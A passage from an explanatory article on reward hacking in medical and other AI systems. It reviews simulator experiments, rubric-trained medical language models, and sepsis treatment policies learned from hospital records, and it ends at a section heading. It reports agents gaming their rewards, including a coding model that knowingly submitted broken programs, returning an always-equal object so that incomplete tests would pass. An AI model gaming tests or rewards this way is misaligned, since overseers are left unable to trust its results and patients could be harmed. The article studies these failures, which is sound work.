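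The heparin pump meets both conditions. Under steady dosing, good test results correlate with good control between tests. Pulsed dosing breaks that correlation and leaves the patient out of range for most of the day. Earlier work required the proxy to stay within some fixed distance of the true reward everywhere, but Laidlaw and colleagues found that in many realistic cases the two differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. Their definition allows this if the base policy rarely or never visits those states.

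Whether an agent counts as reward hacking depends on which base policy people choose. An agent that kept a patient in range for 12 hours a day would be reward hacking compared with a ward that manages 19, but not compared with one that manages 10. An agent that only slightly improves on poor care also doesn't count as reward hacking, even if it could have done much better. But when a device replaces existing treatment, a hospital usually needs to know whether patients end up worse off than before.

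### Neighbouring faults

Reward hacking is one entry in a list of AI safety problems that Challen and colleagues adapted to medicine. The table compares reward hacking with four faults that people may confuse with it. The examples are hypothetical except for the kidney system, which gave more false alarms as acute kidney injury became less common.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
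| Reward hacking | The agent earns the reward without achieving the goal | A heparin pump controls clotting only at the time of the test |
| Negative side effect | The agent achieves a narrow goal and damages something else | A ventilator keeps oxygen up but injures the lungs |
| Unsafe exploration | The agent does harm while trying out actions to learn from them | A heparin pump tries dangerously large doses to control clotting quickly |
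| Distribution shift | Conditions of use differ from those of training | A system that predicts kidney injury becomes less accurate as disease patterns change |
| Oversight that cannot keep up | Supervising the system takes more time than people have | An insulin pump needs a full account of everything the patient has eaten |

One way to tell reward hacking from neighbouring faults is to ask which would remain if the agent had a perfect reward. The pulsed heparin and the injured lungs would no longer earn any reward. Unsafe exploration would remain, because an agent that learns by trial and error has to try doses before it can predict their effects. Distribution shift would also remain, because a policy trained with a perfect reward on simulated adults could still give a child the wrong dose. The insulin pump would still need information about meals.

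The faults can also make one another worse. Challen and colleagues suggest that a heparin system might propose new strategies that need inconveniently frequent and expensive blood tests. A ward that responded by testing less often would lose its best chance of noticing pulsed dosing.

The heparin agent that delays the patient's other medicines by managing the infusion too closely is harder to classify. Challen and colleagues call this a negative side effect, since the agent does control clotting. But if the true reward is the patient's overall welfare, it can also be reward hacking. In the earlier example of the nurse's hour, spending a little more time on heparin than in ordinary practice improved welfare, so time on heparin was a reasonable proxy. Splitting the hour equally gives the other medicines less attention than before but leaves the patient better off, so it has a side effect but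 is not reward hacking. Spending the whole hour on heparin reduces welfare below ordinary practice, which is reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

### Nine flawed rewards in four simulators

For years the evidence of reward hacking was mostly anecdotes, such as the boat that circled for points. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic experiments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote a true reward for each of four simulators and made nine flawed versions to serve as proxies. They then trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward.

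One simulator models road traffic, with an agent controlling a few cars among human drivers. Another models the COVID-19 pandemic using data from Austin, Texas, with an agent that tightens, loosens or keeps social-distancing rules each day. A third is Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane along a river. The fourth is an extended version of the UVA/Padova diabetes simulator, in which the agent uses the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses to set a new dose every five minutes.

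The flaws were of three kinds:

- **Misweighting:** the proxy includes the right aims but gives one of them too much or too little weight.
- **Wrong concept** (which they call "ontological"): the proxy measures something different from what the designers mean, such as speed instead of journey time.
- **Wrong scope:** the proxy measures the right thing in too small an area or over too short a time.

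| Simulator | Kind of flaw | Proxy | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Misweighting | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Misweighting | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Wrong concept | Average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Wrong scope | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
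| COVID-19 | Misweighting | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Wrong concept | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Misweighting | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Wrong concept | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Wrong concept | Health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The main experiment varied the size of the agents' neural networks, in some simulators by a factor of 10,000. Larger networks usually scored higher on the proxy. On five of the nine proxies they did worse on the true reward, and on four of those five the true reward dropped suddenly at a certain size, when the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

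The best-known case involves a car joining a motorway from an on-ramp. The proxy was the average speed of all the cars, while the true reward depended on journey time. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slowed the traffic slightly, but larger ones kept it stopped on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars would average 90 km/h if the car merged, while the 19 on the main road would do 100 km/h if it didn't. Stopping the car raises the average speed of all 20 from 90 to 95 km/h, even though that car never completes its journey.

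The smaller networks drove sensibly, so anyone extrapolating from their results would not have predicted this. For a medical device, a safe result from one version of a policy may likewise not carry over to a larger version trained on the same reward.

Other ways of strengthening the agents had similar effects. When Pan and colleagues gave the agent finer control of a car's acceleration, the proxy return stayed about the same and the true return fell. More COVID-19 testing, which gave the agent better information, also tended to lower the true return slightly. Even proxies that passed the main test were not necessarily safe. In Riverraid, the proxy that underweighted smooth movement counts as harmless in the table, but longer training on it lowered the true return after an initial improvement.

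Reward hacking can occur even when a proxy correlates strongly with the true reward, so designers can't rely on correlation to screen proxies. Pan and colleagues ran each of their agents 30 times and compared the two scores. They often found strong positive correlations where reward hacking occurred, and the only clearly negative one came from the case of the stopped car. A correlation describes the behaviour an agent has shown so far, but training searches for the behaviour with the highest proxy score, for which the correlation may no longer hold.

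They also tested whether software could detect a bad policy without access to the true reward. Each detector compared a new policy's actions with those of a trusted policy that people had checked, and raised an alarm if they differed too much. The score was the probability that a detector rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. All three detectors scored below 60 per cent on at least one task. In the stopped-car case, two detectors scored 53 and 55 per cent. The detector that scored highest on COVID-19, at 88 per cent, scored 57 per cent when the flaw was in the scope of the traffic reward.

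Each test used only 10 to 23 policies, so these percentages are rough. The approach also has a basic difficulty, because how far a policy differs from the trusted one doesn't show whether it is better or worse.

### The true reward is also a choice

In the diabetes experiment, the RL agent did worse on the "true" reward because its treatment cost more, not because it harmed simulated patients. The proxy was a medical measure of glucose risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment. Pan and colleagues had in mind a patient with little money, who might prefer the cheapest treatment to the safest. They priced an emergency visit for low glucose at \$1,350 and a unit of insulin at \$0.32, so preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 units. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used so much more insulin that the total cost rose.

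Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with the roles reversed, so that the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy prioritises saving money on insulin. The agent trained on this proxy let glucose go far outside the healthy range and scored about eight times worse on health than the base policy. Most people would immediately call this reward hacking but would hesitate to say the same of the other case.

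The definition by Skalse and colleagues is symmetric, so it applies in the same way whichever reward is the true one. If an agent can raise one reward while lowering another, it can also do the reverse. The definition can be used to show that health and cost conflict, but people have to decide which is the true reward, and a patient, a hospital and an insurer might decide differently.

The COVID-19 experiment raises the same issue. The larger networks imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They failed only because the true reward also penalised the political damage from imposing rules before people could see the danger. A public health official might call this a good but politically difficult policy. The finding that true reward fell in five of nine cases therefore depends partly on what the researchers chose to value.

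### Medical language models trained on checklists

Since 2025, much of the new evidence has come from large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In RL training, the model's action is to write an answer, and the reward is a score for that answer. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but it can't easily tell whether medical advice is good. Developers therefore often use a rubric, a checklist of criteria written for each question, and have another language model grade the answer. If criterion $i$ has weight $w_i$, and $s_i$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the usual reward is

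$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Rubrics award points for each criterion an answer meets, and some also subtract points for faults. Because the reward is the sum of these points, an answer that omits the one vital piece of advice can regain the lost points by meeting several easy criteria.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the effects of using detailed rubrics to train a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) on medical questions. Its score on rubrics of this kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On the same questions, its score on criteria written by practising doctors and not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The doctors' criteria test whether the answer gets the main decision right for this person, for example by stating clearly that they need emergency care.

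After training, the model wrote answers about four times as long as before. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the doctors' criteria for that case. One criterion required that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in a long text. In another answer, the instruction to call emergency services came after more than 2,000 characters. A doctor would take for granted that urgent advice goes first, but the training reward did not include that constraint.

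The researchers could see the problem before training began. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rephrasing an answer changed it. Developers could run this kind of check with few resources on any reward that they can compute for an altered answer.

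Further tests suggested that the loss came from the way the reward was added up. Making the answers 42 per cent shorter hardly helped. A copy of the model that learned by imitating example answers, with no RL, improved its score on the doctors' criteria to 66.3. The researchers also tried grouping the criteria, giving credit only for meeting a whole group, and adding conditions that cancelled the credit. With these changes, the RL-trained model scored 36.8, which recovered more than a third of the loss but was still far below the untrained model's score. The effect also varied by subject, as the same kind of training improved a model's creative and practical writing on a comparable measure.

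*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates mistakes by the grader from gaps in the rubric. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with either a weak or a strong grader, and checked the grading with a panel of three more capable models. At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit. With the weak grader, the share of this new credit that the whole panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent during training. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The weak grader might, for example, accept an answer that met half of a two-part criterion, or one that was only on the right general topic.

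Better grading did not fix the rubric, however. When the panel compared answers using the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the strong grader to the untrained one on 85.8 per cent of questions. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9 per cent rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead.

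Reward hacking has taken simpler forms in other medical projects. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that added rare diseases to every case because this occasionally earned credit, and a grader that favoured diagnoses vague enough to match many diseases. Early in its training, the model in *Doctor-R1* (2025) repeated sympathetic phrases to raise its empathy score while telling the patient little.

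These studies rely mostly on language models as judges, and none measured patient outcomes. The judges could share some of the faults they were used to detect. Still, in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the criteria came from doctors, and judges from two model families preferred the untrained model's medical answers even when given no criteria.

### Longer training

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents grew stronger. Agents can grow stronger through longer training or a larger network, and recent evidence differs between the two.

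Longer training on a flawed reward often makes the result worse. In the medical run described in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy score and a separate measure of quality rose together until about step 240. Quality then peaked at 31.2 per cent and declined, while the proxy climbed to 72 per cent. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found a steeper fall when they trained a model to write programs and rewarded it for passing an incomplete set of tests. Its pass rate on those tests rose to 86 per cent, while its pass rate on the complete set peaked at 49 per cent near step 100 and then dropped to 12 per cent.

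One of its tricks was to return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every test of the answer passes. At step 40, the model's written reasoning treated this as a correct solution. By step 140, the reasoning stated that the program did not solve the problem, and the model submitted it because the tests would accept it. When the researchers blocked some of the loopholes, the model switched to the others. When they switched to the complete tests, the cheating subsided, but it returned quickly once they restored the incomplete ones. In adapting to changes in the tests, the model was more like a planner that moves its pulses when the ward changes its schedule than like the heparin policy that always doses in the sixth hour.

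Stopping training early would avoid some of the damage if developers knew when to stop, but the turning point differs between runs. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, most of the loss came in the first 50 of 300 steps. In Mahmoud and colleagues' run with a weak grader, performance on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200. The training reward was still rising near the end of that run, so developers could not have used it to detect the decline.

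Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning signal that needs no outside judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the model learns the rubric's criteria, and it stopped narrowing at about the time the panel's scores peaked. The signal can show when the model has stopped learning from the rubric, but not what the rubric omits.

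Longer training doesn't always lead to hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted biases in the grader, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves. Models learned to exploit some of the biases, after widely varying amounts of training, but in two settings they never did. The researchers suspect that the behaviour that would have earned the extra reward was too rare for the model to discover. A flaw in the reward does no harm until the agent finds it, so a run without hacking doesn't prove that the reward is sound.

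### Larger models

The evidence on size is less consistent with the prediction. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models of four sizes to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. The reward depended only on the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusing. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, exploited this in 42.6 per cent of its answers, and the largest, with 32 billion, in 18.3 per cent. But the largest model's answers were worse than those it gave before RL in 54.9 per cent of comparisons. A reward that also depended on the content of the answer reduced that figure to 26.4 per cent.

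In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiments, model size made almost no difference. At first, about 39 per cent of the new credit was undeserved for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters alike, and the share rose by about 25 percentage points for each model.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) examined already-trained coding agents. The agents had to build programs ranging from a simple file reader to a whole operating system kernel, and could see tests of each feature but not tests that combined features. Nearly all passed the visible tests, while more capable models did better on the hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden results grew by about 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, and giving agents more attempts did not reliably close it. One agent produced a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Not all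 of the gap is reward hacking, though, since a weaker model may fail the hidden tests because it can't build the program.

RL training may affect reward hacking more than model size does. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and initial training. The one trained mainly by imitation took illegitimate shortcuts in 0.6 per cent of runs, and the one trained by RL did so in 13.9 per cent. Their later training also differed in other ways, so RL may not account for the whole difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no such shortcuts on the standard tasks, but models with rates near zero took them more often on harder versions. Simple changes to the test environment, such as removing access to files that contained the answers, cut the rate of shortcuts by 88 per cent without making the agents less successful.

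Larger language models sometimes hack less, probably because they are better at the real task before RL starts and can more often succeed without hacking. A dosing network that starts from random weights lacks this advantage because it learns everything about insulin from training on the reward. It is more like the traffic networks of Pan and colleagues than like a chatbot, and its engineers can't count on a larger network to hack less.

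## Sepsis treatment learned from hospital records

A heparin pump can hack its reward because a good test result is only a stand-in for safe clotting. For sepsis, designers can reward survival, which is much closer to what people want and which hospital records usually show. The resulting policy may still be unsafe, because the records may mislead the agent about which doses help, and researchers may use an evaluation method that overrates a bad policy. Researchers have disagreed about the reward, data and evaluation of one such system, the AI Clinician.

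In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure can fall so low that the organs get too little oxygen. Doctors raise blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too much fluid can harm the patient, and vasopressors can strain the heart. Trials have not settled how much of each a particular patient needs, and doctors vary widely in how much they give.

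### How the AI Clinician learned

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They divided each record into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours around the start of sepsis. A clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 patient states, based on 48 variables such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. The agent chose from 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor. It received +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days, −100 if the patient had died, and no other reward.

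The agent never treated anyone. The team counted what had followed each action in each state, and turned the counts into transition probabilities:

$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{N(s, a, s')}{N(s, a)}.$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of times doctors took action $a$ in state $s$, and $N(s,a,s')$ is the number of those times the patient's next state was $s'$. The policy iteration algorithm started from a random policy. It calculated the value of every state under that policy, switched each state to the action with the highest expected return, and repeated these two steps until the policy stopped changing.

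The table of probabilities was based on little data. The training set held 13,666 admissions of about 14 steps each, or roughly 200,000 steps, for 18,750 pairs of state and action. That averages about ten examples per pair, but many pairs had far fewer because doctors favour some treatments over others. The team therefore limited the agent to actions that doctors had taken fairly often and left out any transition seen fewer than five times.

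The researchers built 500 versions of the model, chose the best by its score on the remaining Boston patients, and tested it on 79,073 admissions from 128 other intensive-care units. The chosen version scored 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors who had treated those patients. If we ignore the discount factor, these scores correspond to about 8 and 22 deaths per 100 patients. That would be an extraordinary improvement, since the new treatments tried over the previous 10 to 15 years had all failed to reduce sepsis deaths.

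The AI Clinician generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than patients had received. Its policy would have given them vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, up from 17 per cent. The team found that deaths were lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

The score of 84.5 is an estimate, because no patient in either database had received the AI Clinician's treatment. Estimating from old records how well an untried policy would do is called off-policy evaluation. The team used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would have. For patient $i$, with return $G_i$, the weight and the final estimate are

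$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat{V} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

To see how this can go wrong, suppose doctors make one decision for each of 100 patients, whether to give a drug. They give it to all the severe cases and none of the mild ones.

| Patients | Doctors' choice | Survived | Died | Weight if the new policy never gives the drug |
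|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 mild | No drug | 76 | 4 | 1 |
| 20 severe | Drug | 10 | 10 | 0 |

With 86 survivors and 14 deaths, the doctors score 72. The policy that never gives the drug differs from their treatment in every severe case, so those patients get a weight of zero. Its score is therefore based only on the mild cases, and is (76 − 4)/80 × 100 = 90. If every severe patient would have died without the drug, its true score is 52.

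The method can give the right answer if doctors have sometimes treated hard cases as the new policy would. Suppose they had withheld the drug from one of the 20 severe patients. That is 5 per cent of the group, so this patient gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20 and represents all the severe patients. The estimate is 52 if the patient died, which is correct, and 92 if the patient survived. One patient's outcome therefore determines whether the policy looks much worse or much better than the doctors.

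Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, measure this fragility with the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the example with one untreated severe patient, the effective sample size is about 21, although there are 100 patients. The problem is worse in real treatment because the weights multiply at every step. If doctors agreed with a policy half the time, only about one patient in 16,000 would match it for 14 steps in a row, and the Boston validation set had only 3,417 patients. Komorowski and colleagues softened their policy so that it chose other doses 1 per cent of the time, which gave patients who didn't match a small weight instead of zero. In the first example, the same adjustment would barely change the score of 90.

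### The critique and the reply

In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) questioned a result in the original paper. Komorowski and colleagues had compared the doctors with a "zero drug" policy that never gave fluids or vasopressors, and the zero drug policy scored higher in most of the 500 models. Since withholding all treatment from septic patients is very unlikely to save more of them, Jeter and colleagues suspected a fault in the model or the scoring.

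They then built their own version of the system, because they had requested the original code but not yet received it. They used data from 5,366 patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, with time steps of one hour instead of four. Their best agent scored about 40, while the doctors scored 15 to 20. But between hours 20 and 35 of one patient's chart, the agent advised no treatment for much of the time that blood pressure was below the recommended minimum of 65 mmHg.

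Jeter and colleagues blamed importance sampling. Every death counts against the doctors, but a death hardly counts against the agent if the agent would have treated that patient very differently. They suggested that an agent could learn to "game the system" by choosing different treatments from doctors in difficult cases.

The AI Clinician trained on the table of transition probabilities rather than on the importance-sampling score, so this explanation needs a correction. However, the team used the score to choose one of 500 models, and picking the highest of many estimates favours those that are too high. They picked the model with the highest lower confidence limit, which guards against chance error but not against a bias that shifts the whole interval. Testing the model at other hospitals had the same weakness, because the team used the same scoring method there.

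The AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, replied within weeks in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the zero-drug score reflects only the healthiest patients, since the method discards anyone who received a drug, but denied that this bias explained their own result. If it had, they argued, the AI Clinician would mostly have recommended no drugs, whereas it recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave. They also pointed out that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time.

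They rejected the re-implementation as evidence about their system. It used a different model and a fraction of the patients. It also included only people who had received both treatments, which left out the hard decision of whether to start one. They called the chart a "cherry-picked" example and noted that the patient's own doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little change in dose. The doctors may have had a reason that the records didn't contain.

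The developers are right that the chart can't show what the AI Clinician would have done, because it follows one patient's treatment under another model with a different time step. But the zero-drug result came from the original study, and their explanation of it confirms that the scoring method can rank a dangerous policy above doctors. Showing that the AI Clinician recommends plenty of drugs doesn't remove the concern, because a policy can also disagree with doctors about severe cases by giving more than they did. Those patients lose their weight in the score in the same way. In the 237 states outside those 513, almost a third of the total, doctors had chosen the recommended action 5 per cent of the time or less. The critics gave good reason to doubt the estimate that the AI Clinician was better than doctors, though they did not prove that it was worse.

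The two groups also disagreed about the reward. Jeter and colleagues thought that rewarding only survival kept the agent from learning how doses affect blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues replied that patients care about survival, and that treatments which improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen in the short term can make long-term survival worse. They added that senior doctors often warn junior ones against "making the numbers look good". Rewarding the agent for blood pressure would recreate the problem with the heparin pump.

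An agent rewarded for patients' survival would learn to treat low blood pressure whenever doing so saved lives, if it had unlimited reliable data. It may never learn this from about ten examples per action in each state and a single reward at the end. If the AI Clinician did neglect low blood pressure, the cause is more likely to be its data than its reward.

The four-hour steps could also hide why a drug was given. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure drops sharply and recovers after a vasopressor, all within one step. The summary of that step may show normal pressure and a dose of vasopressor, so the agent could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was "quite coarse" and called it a compromise with the available data. They said their system was "nowhere near ready" to be used as a medical device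 and might have learned some wrong decisions.

### When sicker patients get more of the drug

Even a perfect scoring method can't correct for confounding by indication, the epidemiologists' term for what happens when a helpful drug looks harmful because sicker patients get more of it. Suppose a single state contains two kinds of patient whom the records can't tell apart:

| Patients | Survived with the drug | Survived without it |
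|---|---|---|
| 50 less ill | 10 of 10 | 36 of 40 |
| 50 more ill | 20 of 40 | 4 of 10 |
| All 100 together | 30 of 50 (60%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

The drug raises survival by 10 percentage points in both groups. But doctors gave it mostly to sicker patients, so an agent that sees only the bottom row would learn to withhold it. Increasing the reward for survival would only strengthen this mistake.

The behaviour of agents trained on real records fits this pattern. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) trained deep RL agents on 7,956 sepsis patients from the Boston database. They grouped patients by SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 24. Doctors commonly gave the sickest patients the highest doses of both treatments, but the agents rarely did. For patients with scores below 5, the agents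 were five to seven times as likely as doctors to give a vasopressor. Lu and colleagues suspected that the agents had failed to account for how ill the patients were. They also blamed extrapolation, since the records contain few mildly ill patients on high doses and so little evidence of the damage such doses would do.

Confounding also weakens the AI Clinician's other main result, the low death rate among patients whose doses matched its advice. Jeter and colleagues pointed out that a patient who received 800 millilitres more fluid than the agent recommended may have been sicker from the start. The comparison was also crude, as Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged, because it averaged dose differences over each patient's stay. Someone who got a litre more than recommended and later a litre less therefore counted as a perfect match.

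### The same records, different policies

Lu and colleagues mainly wanted to know how far an agent's advice depends on choices that its designers could reasonably have made differently. They changed one choice at a time and compared the doses. The effect is easy to see in how often each agent gave no vasopressor:

| Who chose the dose | Steps with no vasopressor |
|---|---|
| Doctors, one-hour steps | 84% |
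| Baseline agent, one-hour steps | 40% |
| Same agent with a different type of memory network | 23% |
| Same agent without information on past treatment | 0% |
| Doctors, four-hour steps | 74% |
| Baseline agent, four-hour steps | 29% |

The two memory networks are standard designs that usually perform about equally well, and there is no known medical reason to prefer either. When Lu and colleagues restarted the baseline agent with other random seeds, which set the network's starting weights, the share of steps without a vasopressor also varied, from 27 to 48 per cent. These policies had similar estimated values, so the estimates gave no basis for choosing among them.

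Changing the reward also changed the policies. The baseline agent earned reward whenever a patient's predicted chance of survival improved from one hour to the next. Lu and colleagues replaced this with rewards based on how long the patient lived and on organ function at the end of the stay. The new agents gave high doses of fluid more often, and one gave the maximum dose 40 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for the baseline agent and 10 per cent for doctors. Their policies also varied more between random seeds. The new rewards were closer to what patients want but harder to learn from, because they came late and gave little information about the effect of any single dose.

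Only one of these results pointed to a clear remedy, which is to give the agent information on past treatment. Without it, the agent recommended a vasopressor at every step, which Lu and colleagues called "an obviously harmful strategy". Patients who have already had a lot of treatment are less likely to benefit from more, and doctors are less likely to give it to them. An agent that can't see past treatment therefore learns about the effects of further treatment mainly from patients who were more likely to benefit, and then recommends it for everyone. Three earlier deep RL studies of sepsis had left this information out.

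Sun and Tang later compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays, keeping the rest of the method as similar as possible. Policies learned with one-hour and two-hour steps were the most stable when the training algorithm used a fixed estimate of doctors' behaviour. With another common version of the algorithm, no step length was consistently best. Shorter steps track the patient's condition more closely, but they add decisions at which the policy can differ from the doctors, which makes the importance weights more erratic.

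Their results also show that a policy's high score can depend on very few patients. They gave 100 for survival and 0 for death, and the doctors scored 94.09. One learned policy scored 96.88 with an effective sample size of 2.19, so its apparent advantage depended on about two patients. The policy with the largest effective sample size, 431, scored 94.12, almost the same as the doctors. Across all the policies they examined during selection, scores were close to 100 when the effective sample was small and fell as it grew.

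### The vasopressin study

Researchers have continued to train sepsis policies on hospital records. For example, *Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records*, by Choi, Oh and colleagues, used records from 16,744 admissions. The most prominent recent study addresses a narrower question than the AI Clinician did. Patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure stays low despite fluids, usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first. Doctors can then add a second drug, vasopressin, but have little guidance on when.

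In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (JAMA, 2025), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues trained an agent on the records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. The agent's only decision each hour was whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combined survival in hospital with blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. The team then tested the learned rule on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

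The rule would have started vasopressin in 87 per cent of these patients, whereas doctors started it in 31 per cent. It also tended to start vasopressin earlier, when patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine. In hours when doctors acted as the rule advised, the adjusted odds of death were 19 per cent lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate is high, did worse than the doctors. The study avoids some of the AI Clinician's weaknesses because it has one yes-or-no action, hourly steps and an analysis of deaths that doesn't rely on importance sampling alone.

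Confounding remains a serious possibility. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value of 1.46, which means that to explain the whole result, an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both death and following the rule by a risk ratio of about 1.5. That is a modest requirement in intensive care. The model had no information on the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it, and either could affect both treatment and survival. However, the team ran two checks designed to produce a false association if confounding was severe, and neither produced a statistically significant one.

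The result also depended on the kinds of choices that Lu and colleagues had examined. It was no longer statistically significant with two-hour time steps, or when every part of the reward had equal weight. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 changed the odds ratio to 0.91, with a confidence interval that included 1 (no effect).

Randomised trials give the rule little independent support. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the study for intensive-care doctors, notes that earlier trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials did not test this rule, so they don't refute it. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah says the study does not show that RL makes these decisions better than clinicians. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for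 randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

### Tests with doctors and patients

The AI Clinician's developers planned to test it in British hospitals. In the first stage, described in the UK Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, the system would run in "shadow mode" at two NHS trusts, making recommendations for real patients without showing them to the doctors on duty. A second stage would show doctors the recommendations. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* gives a planned enrolment of 15, which is enough to check that the software works but far too few to detect a change in deaths. Members of the team also retrained the system with safety penalties, as Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) report in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*.

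A follow-up study was due to run the system in real time in intensive care, with 64 participants, between February and June 2023. According to AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2*, the study's registry entry has not changed since February 2023 and its status is unknown. Neither study appears to have published results on patients, and no randomised trial has shown that a learned sepsis policy saves lives.

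The closest recent evidence comes from doctors treating patients on paper. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) studied a related system that isn't strictly RL. The system finds similar past patients, estimates the risk of death under 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment, and recommends the one with the lowest risk. On the records of 6,928 patients, it scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors when evaluated by importance sampling.

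The system's average score hid a weakness in difficult cases. Among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems, it scored 2.98 points below the doctors, and it also scored below them where the reasonable treatments varied widely. These scores were too uncertain to show that it was worse than the doctors in either group, but its advantage was significantly smaller than for other patients. Severity alone did not explain the drop, since the system kept most of its advantage among patients with high SOFA scores. Unlike the zero-drug policy, it lost its lead in difficult cases under importance sampling. The researchers found this only because they scored those cases separately.

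They then gave 228 critical-care physicians up to six difficult written cases each, and five sepsis experts rated the possible treatments. Without advice, the physicians chose an optimal treatment in 47.1 per cent of decisions. With a single recommendation from the system, they did so in 56.3 per cent, although the difference was not statistically significant. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen an optimal treatment in 31.8 per cent. When the advice was poor, many chose a slightly different dose, which was often optimal.

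## Safety rules as penalties and as constraints

The original AI Clinician, an agent that gave advice on treating sepsis, had no rule against choices that any doctor would recognise as dangerous. In the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), two members of the team recall that a safety engineer working with them identified this as a hazard. They responded by deducting points from the reward for such choices. The main alternative is to leave the reward unchanged and give the agent a separate limit on harm.

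### Penalties for unsafe doses

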